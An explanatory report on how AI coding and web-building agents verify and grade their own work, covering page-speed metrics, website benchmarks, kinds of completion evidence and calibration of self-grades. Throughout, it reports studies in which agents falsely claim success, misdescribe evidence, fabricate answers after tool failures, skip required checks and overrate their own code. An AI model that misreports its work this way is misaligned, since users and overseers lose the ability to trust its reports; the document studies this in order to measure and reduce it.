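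The rating of Kenny's click with heavy effects depends on the test. It took 270 ms on the throttled desktop, which would need improvement, and 620 ms on the phone, which would be poor. The plain click took 67 ms on the unthrottled desktop, well within the good range, but was close to the 200 ms limit on the phone.

A normal Lighthouse run can't measure INP, because nobody taps anything while the page loads. Developers often use Total Blocking Time as a substitute. It is the total time that tasks occupy the main thread beyond the first 50 ms of each task.

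Total Blocking Time counts only the part of each task beyond 50 ms, which makes the difference between desktop and phone results larger than the difference in processor speed. Suppose a page runs ten tasks of 40 ms each on a desktop. None exceeds 50 ms, so the Total Blocking Time is zero. On a processor four times slower, each task takes 160 ms and adds 110 ms, for a total of 1,100 ms. This may help explain the large gap in the Web Almanac's laboratory tests from July 2025, in which the median was 92 ms for desktop pages, below the 200 ms threshold for a good result, and 1,916 ms for mobile pages.

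Neither the Core Web Vitals nor Total Blocking Time measures how smoothly an animation runs. A game could load quickly and respond promptly to the first tap but still draw only 15 frames a second. To test a game, the agent has to record frame times itself during play, preferably in the busiest scene.

### Laboratory scores and real visitors

Lighthouse produces laboratory data by testing a page under chosen conditions. Field data come from real visits, on whatever phones and connections people use. Google collects field data from Chrome users and publishes them in the Chrome UX Report.

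To pass, a site needs good results in at least 75% of visits. The site in Google's April report had a good LCP in only 68% of page loads over 28 days. Its 75th-percentile LCP was 2.9 seconds, so it failed the overall assessment. Its INP passed, with good results in 83% of visits.

An agent that has just finished a website has no field data because nobody has visited the site yet, so its self-grade has to rely on laboratory tests. These tests are good for comparing two versions of a page, since the conditions stay the same, but less reliable for predicting what visitors will experience.

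The Web Almanac reports that the median Total Blocking Time for mobile pages rose by 58% in laboratory tests between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that pages had become slower to respond. But the share of websites with good INP on real phones rose from 74% to 77%. The Web Almanac suggests that one reason may be that people had bought faster phones while the laboratory tests kept emulating the same one. An agent's throttled test could therefore underestimate a page's speed on real phones as well as overestimate it.

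A page that responds quickly on a desktop may still respond slowly on a phone. In field data from July 2025, 97% of websites had good INP on desktops, but only 77% did on phones. If both figures cover the same sites, at least 20 of every 97 that passed on desktops failed on phones. A page that is slow even on a fast desktop will almost certainly be slow on a phone, so Shopify slightly overstates the problem when it claims that a test on a fast desktop without throttling "tells you nothing" about mobile performance.

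The result also depends on which page is tested. In 2025, 80% of home pages had good INP on phones, compared with 69% of inner pages, which often have more complicated parts such as filters and forms. A Lighthouse score for the restaurant's home page would be weak evidence about its booking form.

Field data from the Chrome UX Report cover only visits by Chrome users, so they would be of little use to a restaurant whose guests mostly use Safari on iPhones. Other browsers have recently begun to support LCP and INP, so the restaurant could collect these measurements from its own visitors.

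### The speed of agent-built sites and what benchmarks score

Researchers don't seem to have published a controlled study of how fast agent-built websites run on phones. In such a study, several agents would build the same sites, and researchers would measure each site's speed on real phones or with calibrated throttling. Recent comparisons of agent-built sites cover other qualities. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) tests 90 generated websites for accessibility, and *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) examines the structure of code from the website builders v0, Lovable and Replit.

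Benchmarks for building websites mostly score whether a site works and how it looks. *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 101 descriptions of websites to build. A second agent then operated the finished sites in a browser and checked 647 expected results, such as whether a search returned the right users. GPT-4o also graded each site's appearance from 1 to 5. Neither score includes speed, so a site that took ten seconds to return the right users could still pass the search check.

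Later benchmarks also emphasise function. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) runs 964 tests of complete tasks in a browser, and *WebTestBench* (2026), which evaluates agents as testers, covers functionality, constraints, interaction and content. *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out that tests with predefined targets do not assess any other behaviour. That includes speed if no target covers it.

Several benchmarks include phone-sized screens. One part of *Vision2Web* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents pictures of the same page at desktop, tablet and phone sizes, and has a model grade how closely the result matches each picture. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026), which uses that benchmark, reports a separate visual score for each device. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) has a model grade phone and tablet screenshots for readable text, working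 navigation and buttons of at least 44 pixels. *RefCraft* (2026) adds browser measurements of how a page adapts to different screens. These checks can reveal a page that doesn't fit a phone, but a page that passes them may still run slowly.

*LongWebBench* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of two benchmarks that use Lighthouse, tested how well models rebuild long web pages from screenshots taken at a desktop size of 1,920 by 1,080. It averaged the Lighthouse scores for performance, accessibility, best practices and search-engine readiness into a single "code quality" score. A page with 60 for performance and 100 for everything else would get 90, so a slow page can still have a high average. When the models received each screenshot as a single image, GPT-4o had the highest code quality of the 13 models, at 95.6, but the second-lowest score for reproducing the original page.

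*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a speed study of agent-built pages, and it keeps Lighthouse's performance score separate. It collected 1,572 real requests for web applications and tested 12 language models and two agents, Manus and MiniMax Agent. Each agent built only 165 pages because people had to enter the requests by hand.

Both agents scored below average on performance, Manus by 0.05 standard deviations and MiniMax Agent by 0.12. MiniMax-M2, which Liu and colleagues treat as MiniMax Agent's base model, scored 0.04 above average when it wrote pages without the agent. Liu and colleagues attribute the agents' low scores to more complex pages and greater use of files from other websites. This explanation is plausible, but the differences are small and the agents built far fewer pages than the models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Codex all did worse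 than either agent. The results cover only two 2025-era agents and don't show that agents in general build slow pages.

The two benchmarks also provide little information about performance on phones. One benchmark's mobile test opens each page with an emulated iPhone 12 Pro and checks only whether the page is too wide for the screen, deducting one point for each pixel of overflow. In both benchmarks, Lighthouse loaded the pages from a server on the test machine, and the descriptions of the audits don't include the throttling settings.

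The results may also be missing some of the slowest pages. Lighthouse failed to score some pages in WebCoderBench, partly because of timeouts, and Liu and colleagues left those pages out of the averages instead of scoring them as zero. For one model, this removed 45 of the 1,572 pages from the performance results. If any of those pages timed out because they were slow, the model's average is too high.

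## What agents accept as proof that the work is done

Once an agent has chosen its test conditions, it needs evidence that the work succeeds under them. For the restaurant's booking page, it could check that the site starts without an error, run tests it wrote itself, look at a screenshot, book a table as a guest would, or look for the booking in the database. An agent may write "done" after any of these checks, but they prove very different things. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

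| Evidence | What it establishes | A fault on the booking page that it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | The computer could carry out the instructions | The form saves nothing |
| The agent's own tests pass | The code does what the agent expected, in the cases it thought of | The agent misread the request and tested for the wrong behaviour |
| A screenshot looks right | The page looked right at one moment on one screen | The "Book" button does nothing |
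| A user's task can be completed | One route through the page works from start to finish | The guest sees a confirmation, but the booking has the wrong date |
| The final state matches the request | The stored result is the one the user asked for | The agent deleted another guest's booking to free the table |

The order is approximate, because a screenshot can show an ugly layout that a correct database entry would not. Even the strongest evidence applies only to the conditions that were tested.

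### Code that runs

Code can run without an error because it does nothing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes a developer who reported errors about missing database tables to an agent. The agent added a step to create the tables at start-up and claimed that the tables would now exist before anything needed them. When the developer restarted the server, the same errors came back. The new step skipped any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block began with one, so the step created no tables and raised no error.

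A successful run also does not show that the code still works after later edits. In *AgentSWE*, four of the six unsupported reports on building a new agent described code as working when it had never run in its final form.

In business software, code that runs without errors is weak evidence that the task is done. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) created a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent received a written task, company rules and a command line, which it used to write and run code on the live system. One task was to supply 40 office chairs to one customer within seven days and 30 to another within ten. The agent had to stay within both customers' budgets, keep a gross margin of at least 25% and spend as little as possible on materials. After each run, a separate program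 compared the database with the correct result.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor. It did worse on tasks that required more decisions. One rule allowed purchases only from American vendors. The database had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent selected vendors whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern". In another task, it had to scrap circuit boards with water damage. It assumed the boards were in a fridge, searched for a storage location of that name and found nothing. It concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse.

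Neither mistake produced an error message. Wrong field names and missing code libraries did, and those messages gave the agent something specific to fix. Odoo's checks rejected badly formed entries but accepted orders that broke the company's rules. The agent "almost always reported success", whether its solution was right or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues give no count for this, and they tested only two models on 20 scenarios, so their study is better evidence of how such failures happen than of how often they do.

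### Tests the agent wrote itself

A test checks whether code produces the expected result, not only whether it runs. But when an agent writes the test, it also chooses the expected result. If the agent has misunderstood the request, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the test, so the wrong code passes.

Agents can misunderstand the same request repeatedly. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models on 50 real bug reports from five Python projects, five times per model on each bug. He recorded how often the agent submitted a patch and how often the patch resolved the bug, meaning it passed the project's tests. He called it a "silent semantic failure" when an agent submitted a patch in all five runs and none worked.

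| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that resolved the bug | Bugs with five patches and no success | Share of all unsuccessful runs that came from those bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |

A company that judged agents by how often they delivered a patch would prefer GPT-5 to Gemini, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Running the agent again wouldn't reliably expose the problem, because for most bugs a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. A user could see five confident submissions and take their agreement as a sign of quality.

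One of the bugs was in astropy, a library for astronomers. When a user added a certain kind of array to a table, the library silently converted it to another type. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future. It submitted a patch in all five runs, and every patch failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake, in about seven steps per run. A test based on the same reading of the bug report would check for the warning, so it would pass.

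Mehta overstates his measurements when he describes the repeated wrong patches as nearly identical. For GPT-5, their textual overlap averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patches for unrelated bugs averaged 0.01, but that is a weak comparison because they usually change different files. He also compared the repeated wrong patches with patches for bugs that a model never fixed and submitted patches for in only some runs. Those patches were less alike than the ones from silent failures, which supports the idea of a repeated misreading. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so this second comparison could not include it.

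Self-written tests did little to correct these misreadings. When Mehta required GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before changing any code, it still resolved 44% of runs. The number of bugs for which all five patches failed fell from 19 to 16. This fits the idea that the tests were based on the agent's misunderstanding, but the tests also lengthened the average run from 10.5 steps to 17.2, and Mehta attributes losses on the more complex projects to that extra work.

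He also gave the models bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. An agent that tried to reproduce the bug should have found nothing wrong and stopped. Instead, every model edited the working code in between 60% and 90% of its runs. This part of the study covered only ten bugs, with 50 runs per model.

Submitting a patch isn't quite the same as claiming success, and Mehta did not count what the agents wrote to the user. He credits Gemini with failing "honestly" because it often submitted nothing. But in all five runs on one bug, it reread the same files until it reached the 250-step limit, without reporting that it had failed. All the projects were in Python, and all the agents used the same simple harness. Faulty hidden tests might explain some of the eight bugs that no model fixed in any run.

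An agent can misdescribe the evidence even when a check leads it to the right verdict. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts.

### A screenshot that looks right

Software developer Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, a social app for live music, mostly with a coding agent. In spring 2026 the agent redesigned the app's festival pages. The server code compiled, 543 browser tests passed and none failed, and the screenshots looked fine. In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) recounts accepting the change and opening the live site. The banner at the top was a solid black rectangle, the cards on the index page did not respond to clicks, and half the page did not match the design.

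The banner was black because a text-formatting mistake had produced an invalid colour code in its image. Clicking the cards did nothing because the agent had reused a component that silently dropped the click instruction.

A screenshot can't show that a card doesn't respond to clicks. A test could have caught this only if it had clicked a card on the new page and checked the result. Meiklejohn doesn't say how many of the 543 tests covered the redesign, so the total doesn't show how well the agent had tested it. The black banner is harder to explain, because a screenshot of the finished page should have shown it. The screenshots may have been of a different version or a different part of the page.

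The redesign took five more code changes to deliver. The first removed the faulty version, and the others rebuilt it behind a switch, added a missing button and improved the cards. According to Meiklejohn, a person who tapped the page once would have found the original faults.

He also keeps a database of the agent's notable failures, which gained 22 entries in one week and 34 in the next. In 27 of those 56 entries (48%), the agent had claimed that something worked and the user found that it didn't. Eleven of the 27 were from the first week and 16 from the second.

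These counts come from one developer on one project, and he labelled the incidents himself. They include only failures, so they can't show what share of the agent's claims were false. Over the same two weeks, Meiklejohn added 52 automatic safeguards, each in response to a specific incident. For example, one blocks an upload unless the tests have run since the latest change, because the agent had once relied on an old test run from another version of the code. False claims hardly changed as a share of recorded incidents, but there was no comparison period, so the safeguards may have prevented incidents without it showing in these data.

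Some features work or fail only at a particular moment. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes one that should mark a concert as live when it starts. Meiklejohn found it broken for the seventh time in thirteen days while the band was on stage. A screenshot taken between concerts could look the same whether the feature worked or not.

The difference between looking right and working also appears in a larger study. *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 coding systems the designs for 18 web and Android applications. An automatic tester then located each control in the finished application and tried to use it. On the web, the systems averaged 0.642 out of 1 for putting controls in the right place and 0.543 for making them work.

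In an audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that didn't respond. That figure sounds worse than it is, because each web design has about 325 interactive parts and a single dead button is enough to count. The automatic tester also agreed with human judges in only 88% of cases, so some of the controls it marked as dead may have worked. The lower average score for behaviour is stronger evidence than the 90.1%.

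Many agents in Guo and colleagues' study did not use the evidence they had. In 44.5% of runs they never opened the pictures of the design, and in 73% they skipped the page-by-page self-check that their instructions required.

### A user's task completed

By using a page as a user would, an agent can discover that a card ignores clicks, but one successful path through the site leaves the others untested. A site can take ordinary bookings correctly and still accept invalid ones. *WebTestBench*, which evaluates testing agents, separates a site's main functions under normal use from its constraints, such as rejecting invalid input, preventing double bookings and handling empty lists.

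An agent can also reach the last screen of a task and wrongly conclude that the task succeeded. A booking page may display "Your table is reserved" because the code shows that message after every click, even when the database has rejected the booking. An agent that stops at the message hasn't checked whether the booking was saved.

Agents can also carry out every step correctly and still fail the task. *RUIBench* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on controlling robots, where an arm could complete each movement without an error and leave the object in the wrong place. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. The agents made most of their completion claims without looking at the scene again.

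The agents already had much of the evidence they needed. A fresh model, shown only the final camera images the agents had received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. These results come from 30 robot tasks, with a smaller set for the image review, so they may not carry over to websites, though many people use the same two tools to build websites.

### The final state and the 160 browser runs

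A developer working alone tested a browser agent by checking the final state of the page against a hidden success condition for each task. He separately recorded whether the agent claimed success.

The main experiment tested two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, on four tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. No agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs. The task succeeded in 64 runs. In 91, the agent claimed success although the page did not meet the condition. The other five ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion.

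The results depended heavily on the task. Both models logged in to a website correctly in all 40 attempts. They made false claims in 38 of 40 runs on a task that involved counting page elements, and in 39 of 40 on one with changing controls. On a deletion task, Mistral Small made 12 false claims in 20 runs and gpt-oss-120b made two. The models might have failed almost every run of two tasks partly because the hidden success condition was stricter than the instructions, so the totals are weak evidence about browser tasks in general.

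In a separate test, the developer ended Mistral Small's login session partway through by deleting the browser's cookies and reloading the page. The login form reappeared, and the agent reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. Neither model had reported any failures when the screen showed no such obvious sign.

The developer also ran an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the login task. In 34 of 89 runs, it logged in, recognised the "Logout" link as proof of success and then clicked it. It finished by reporting that the visible "Login" link showed it had logged in. A check made just before that click would have passed, so the check has to come after the agent's last action.

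All three models are small compared with the leading ones, and the contrast between silent and visible failure comes from 20 runs of one model on one task. The developer wrote the harness, ran it and analysed the results himself, and he says nobody else has replicated the results. The company that hosted the Llama model has since withdrawn it, so he can't repeat that part.

An agent can also reach the correct final state through a bad process. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues on customer-service agents that reached the right result after skipping a required check or inventing a message. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's reported successes involved such violations. In the restaurant example, a check that looks only for the new booking would miss that the agent had cancelled someone else's to make room.

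### How common false success reports are

Advani compared agents' claims with the final state in two collections of existing runs. One contained 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, with a database check at the end of each. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani labeled the closing messages of those failures by searching for phrases that claimed completion or admitted failure, and a human review of 200 cases agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. The other collection, AppWorld, covers tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. Its agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their language.

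The published rates from these and other studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| Setting and source | Rate | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail customer service (Advani) | 45–48% | Failed runs |
| Telecom customer service (Advani) | 3% | Failed runs |
| Personal apps (Advani) | 75.8% | Failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict |
| Robot control (*RUIBench*) | 70.9–82.1% | Failed runs |
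| The 160 browser runs | 95% | Failed runs, including those that ran out of steps |
| Real coding sessions (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*) | 37% | All 435 sampled reports |

The rate for real coding sessions counts any false or unsupported claim about the work, including a wrong explanation of a fault that the agent did fix, so it does not measure how often agents falsely report success. A separate part of that study covered 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success.

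A user who reads "done" wants to know how often that word is wrong, which the share of failed runs reported as successes doesn't show. Across the three customer-service fields, Advani found 616 false success reports and 8,146 successful runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. The same calculation for the 160 browser runs gives 59%. If two agents both report most of their failures as successes, the one that fails less often will still make more reliable claims.

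The models also differed widely. In customer service, GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The AppWorld runs used much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani also left out two agent designs that recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result, because those verdicts contained no information.

The rate in telecom may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks could check the state of the device, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent could act on the system. If the customer replies that the phone still has no signal, the failure is hard to overlook. But Advani's data include only one field where the customer could do this, with 15 false success reports, and Advani warns that other differences between the fields could be responsible.

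### Failures with and without an error message

The cases suggest that agents tend to notice failures that produce an error message or some other obvious sign, and to miss those that don't. In Odoo, the agent fixed broken code but not purchases that violated company rules. Mistral Small reported the lost login session, while Meiklejohn's agent overlooked cards that failed silently. Most of the phone faults described earlier, such as an oversized canvas or a button hidden behind a keyboard, also raise no error.

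Part of this pattern may have another explanation. An agent usually tries to fix the errors it sees while working, so the faults that remain when it writes its report are mostly ones that never produced an error. False reports would then mostly concern these silent faults, even if the agent was equally willing to admit faults that did produce errors.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by making the failures impossible to fix. They asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made every call to the tool return something unusable. Sometimes the tool reported an error, and sometimes it reported "ok" but the value was hidden, corrupted, out of date or missing. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025.

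Under a prompt like those used in real products, the model never gave a false answer or a false reason for not answering when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but replaced the value with the word "REDACTED", the model did one or the other in 45.3% of cases. This fell to 3.5% when the tool's reply broke off before the value, so an obvious gap could also alert the model. Whether these responses are mistakes or dishonesty is a separate question.

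The model could recognise most of the bad values when it had to look for them. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and the overall rate of false answers and false reasons fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Three other models also gave more false answers under the product-style prompt than under a neutral one. But each test was a single lookup with simulated tools, which is much simpler than hours of work on a website.

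Leaving work undone is another failure that produces no error, as when agents skipped files in the review tasks of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Agents explicitly claimed that 52.8% of the incomplete reviews were complete, and they did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that made these false claims missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The tasks covered only five scenarios, designed to require a thorough review, so the rates may be lower in easier work.

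Agents sometimes admit a gap without an error to prompt them, as they did in 19.6% of incomplete runs in the same file reviews. An error signal also doesn't guarantee an honest report. In 8.3% of the runs studied by Guo and colleagues, the agent reported success after one of its own checks had failed. When agents in *RUIBench* received reports of which robot actions had failed, the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Those percentages would fit 14 and 13 episodes out of 16, so the difference may be a single episode.

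The evidence is too limited to say how strongly the pattern holds for capable agents on long tasks. Sethi and colleagues controlled the error signal but used short lookups, while the studies of longer work mostly compared different tasks or different kinds of failure. A direct test would put the same fault into two copies of a website, show an error message in only one, and count how often agents report the fault in each.

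## How far agents' self-grades depart from their real results

When an agent reports only "done", the report is either true or false. When it gives a probability or a score, researchers can also measure how far off it was and in which direction. If an agent always grades itself 20 points too high, a company can correct its grades, but if the grades are equally high for good and bad work, the company can't use them to tell the two apart.

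### Overconfidence, calibration and discrimination

Overconfidence is an agent's average predicted chance of success minus its actual success rate. An agent that predicts 70% on average and completes 40% of its tasks is overconfident by 30 percentage points. If the result is negative, the agent is underconfident.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. Suppose an agent gives five tasks a 90% chance of success and fails them all, and gives five others a 10% chance and completes them all. It predicted 50% on average and succeeded 50% of the time, so its measured overconfidence is zero, although every grade was badly wrong.

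Calibration compares grades with results at each level. Among the tasks that a well-calibrated agent grades at 80%, about 80% succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the tasks into groups with similar grades, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the gap between the average grade and the success rate in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

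ECE = (*n*₁/*N*) × |*g*₁ − *s*₁| + … + (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*g*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

*N* is the total number of tasks, *n* is the number of tasks in a group, *g* is the group's average grade, and *s* is its success rate. A perfectly calibrated agent has an ECE of 0. The agent whose errors cancelled out has an ECE of 0.9.

Discrimination is how well grades separate successes from failures, whatever their average level. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher grade than a randomly chosen failure. The version in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) counts a tie as half:

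AUROC = P(success has the higher grade) + ½ × P(grades are equal)

Perfect separation gives 1. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does giving every task the same grade.

### An example with ten booking pages

Suppose an agent builds booking pages for ten restaurants, and four of the pages work. It gives five pages a 90% chance of working and the other five 50%.

| Number of pages | Pages that work | Agent's grade | Grade after a 30-point cut |
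|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 (60%) | 90% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 50% | 20% |

The agent's average self-grade is 70% and its success rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. The gap is the same in both groups, which makes the expected calibration error (ECE) 0.3. Lowering every grade by 30 points brings overconfidence and ECE to zero.

The cut doesn't improve discrimination because it leaves the order of the grades unchanged. Four working pages and six broken ones make 24 pairs. The working page has the higher grade in 12 pairs, the two grades are equal in 10, and the broken page has the higher grade in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71, both before and after the cut.

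The two measures matter for different decisions. Someone who has time to check only five pages should choose the five with the lowest grades, which include four of the six broken ones. The cut doesn't affect that choice, but it could stop a restaurant owner from publishing a page unchecked because its grade was 90%.

If the agent had graded all ten pages at 40%, its ECE would also be zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the grades would not help choose which pages to check. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the grade and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It reflects both calibration and how well the grades separate successes from failures, and lower is better. It is 0.29 for the original grades, 0.20 after the cut and 0.24 for a flat 40%.

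Studies differ in how they treat ties. The AUROC formula in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives no credit for them, which would lower the result for the ten pages from 0.71 to 0.50. The difference matters for agents that often repeat the same few grades.

### Grades before, during and after coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and fresh copies of each model graded that model's attempts.

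Before an attempt, the grader saw only the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the record of the work so far. After the attempt, it saw the finished patch applied to the code. The graders had read-only access, so the results show how well a model can grade without running code or tests. An agent that has run its own patch has more evidence and might grade better or worse.

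| Model (actual success rate) | Grade | Average predicted success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After the work, asked to find bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After the work | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After the work, asked to find bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
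| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After the work, asked to find bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

After attempting the tasks, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Most of the serious errors were on failed attempts. Across all the methods, graders rated 62% of failed attempts as at least 70% likely to have succeeded, but rated only 11% of successful attempts as less than 30% likely to have done so.

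For all three models, grades made before the work had a higher AUROC than ordinary grades made after it, even though the earlier graders had less information. In one task on the web browser qutebrowser, a grader put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because the agent would need to know the exact name of a Chromium setting. Another grader put it at 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

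The differences in AUROC are small, from 0.02 to 0.09, and none is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The same pattern in three models is some evidence that the effect is real, but it is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because the models all attempted the same 100 tasks.

A grader can also get a high AUROC across different tasks just by separating easy tasks from hard ones. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore recommends also comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. A grade made before the work starts can't distinguish between two attempts, since neither exists yet. Such a grade may help a company decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which of several patches to accept.

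Kaddour and colleagues also write that models were less well calibrated after doing the work than before, but their figures support this only for GPT-5.2-Codex. Claude's expected calibration error hardly changed, and Gemini's fell.

The agents' confidence fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, 10 points below its actual success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, which improved its ECE to 0.19, but its AUROC was still only 0.53. Like the cut in the booking example, this drop lowered grades for both good and bad work. Claude's estimates fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38). Gemini was the exception, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and last checkpoints.

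### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

In another test, the researchers told the grader to look for problems before giving a probability, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. One patch that failed was meant to make the book catalogue OpenLibrary return an extra identifier. The ordinary grader found the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding grader followed the data further, found that a later step would leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

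The new instructions improved calibration for all three models but more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 a task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the gain came from lower grades overall, which fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failing ones. Its AUROC didn't improve.

Platt scaling, a simple form of rescaling, reduced GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-finding. It uses tasks with known results to fit a curve that converts an agent's grades into more realistic probabilities, so the user needs a record of past results. Rescaling can't reveal which patches are bad, even when it produces a low ECE. Giving every patch a 35% chance would have had an ECE of zero without separating good patches from bad ones.

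The other two models lowered their grades more for failing patches than for working ones, as they would if they were finding real faults. Gemini lowered its grades by 18 points for failing patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude by 16 and 8. But neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, the study could easily have missed a real effect or produced a false one.

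Combining grades shows the same trade-off. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the grades made before and after the work, AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, the best result for each model. The combined grades were also the most overconfident, by 44 and 46 points. They could help rank patches but would be badly misleading as probabilities.

Agreement between models was a poor sign of success. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were right. With the bug-finding instructions, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those predictions were right.

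### Whether models favour their own work

Models might be overconfident because they prefer work that resembles their own. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini grade each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches 74% on average and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%. Both gaps may partly reflect the quality of the patches, since GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. Both models were overconfident whichever patches they graded, so a preference for their own work can't be the main explanation. Claude was not part of this test.

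In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) made a much larger comparison using newer models. They had ten models carry out series of requests on real Python projects. For each model, they paired 109 wrong solutions it had submitted as finished with correct solutions it had written for the same requests. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 solutions, accepting or rejecting each one without knowing who had written it.

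The table shows four of the ten reviewers. When a reviewer only accepts or rejects, its AUROC is the average of the share of correct work it accepts and the share of wrong work it rejects. The last column gives the AUROC calculated this way from the published rates.

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 0.58 |
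| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 0.51 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten reviewers but was still close to guessing. GPT-6 Astra caught more wrong solutions than Opus 5.5 only because it rejected more solutions of both kinds, correct and wrong. The reviewers also wrote tests for the code, but their tests passed the correct solution and failed the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of pairs.

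The three GPT models graded their own solutions much more leniently than other models'. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct solutions, by a similar margin, so they seem to have given familiar-looking code higher grades without judging it more accurately. Half of the solutions they reviewed were wrong, yet each GPT model accepted about two-thirds or more of its own. A model can be overconfident about its own code even when it is too strict with code from other models.

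Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong solutions and 75% of those from other models, but four of the ten reviewers showed no clear preference for their own solutions.

Ordinary faults may be easier to find than these results suggest, because every wrong solution had already got past the agent that wrote it. Kaddour and colleagues' graders also saw many different tasks and could gain from recognising hard ones, which graders of the matched pairs could not do.

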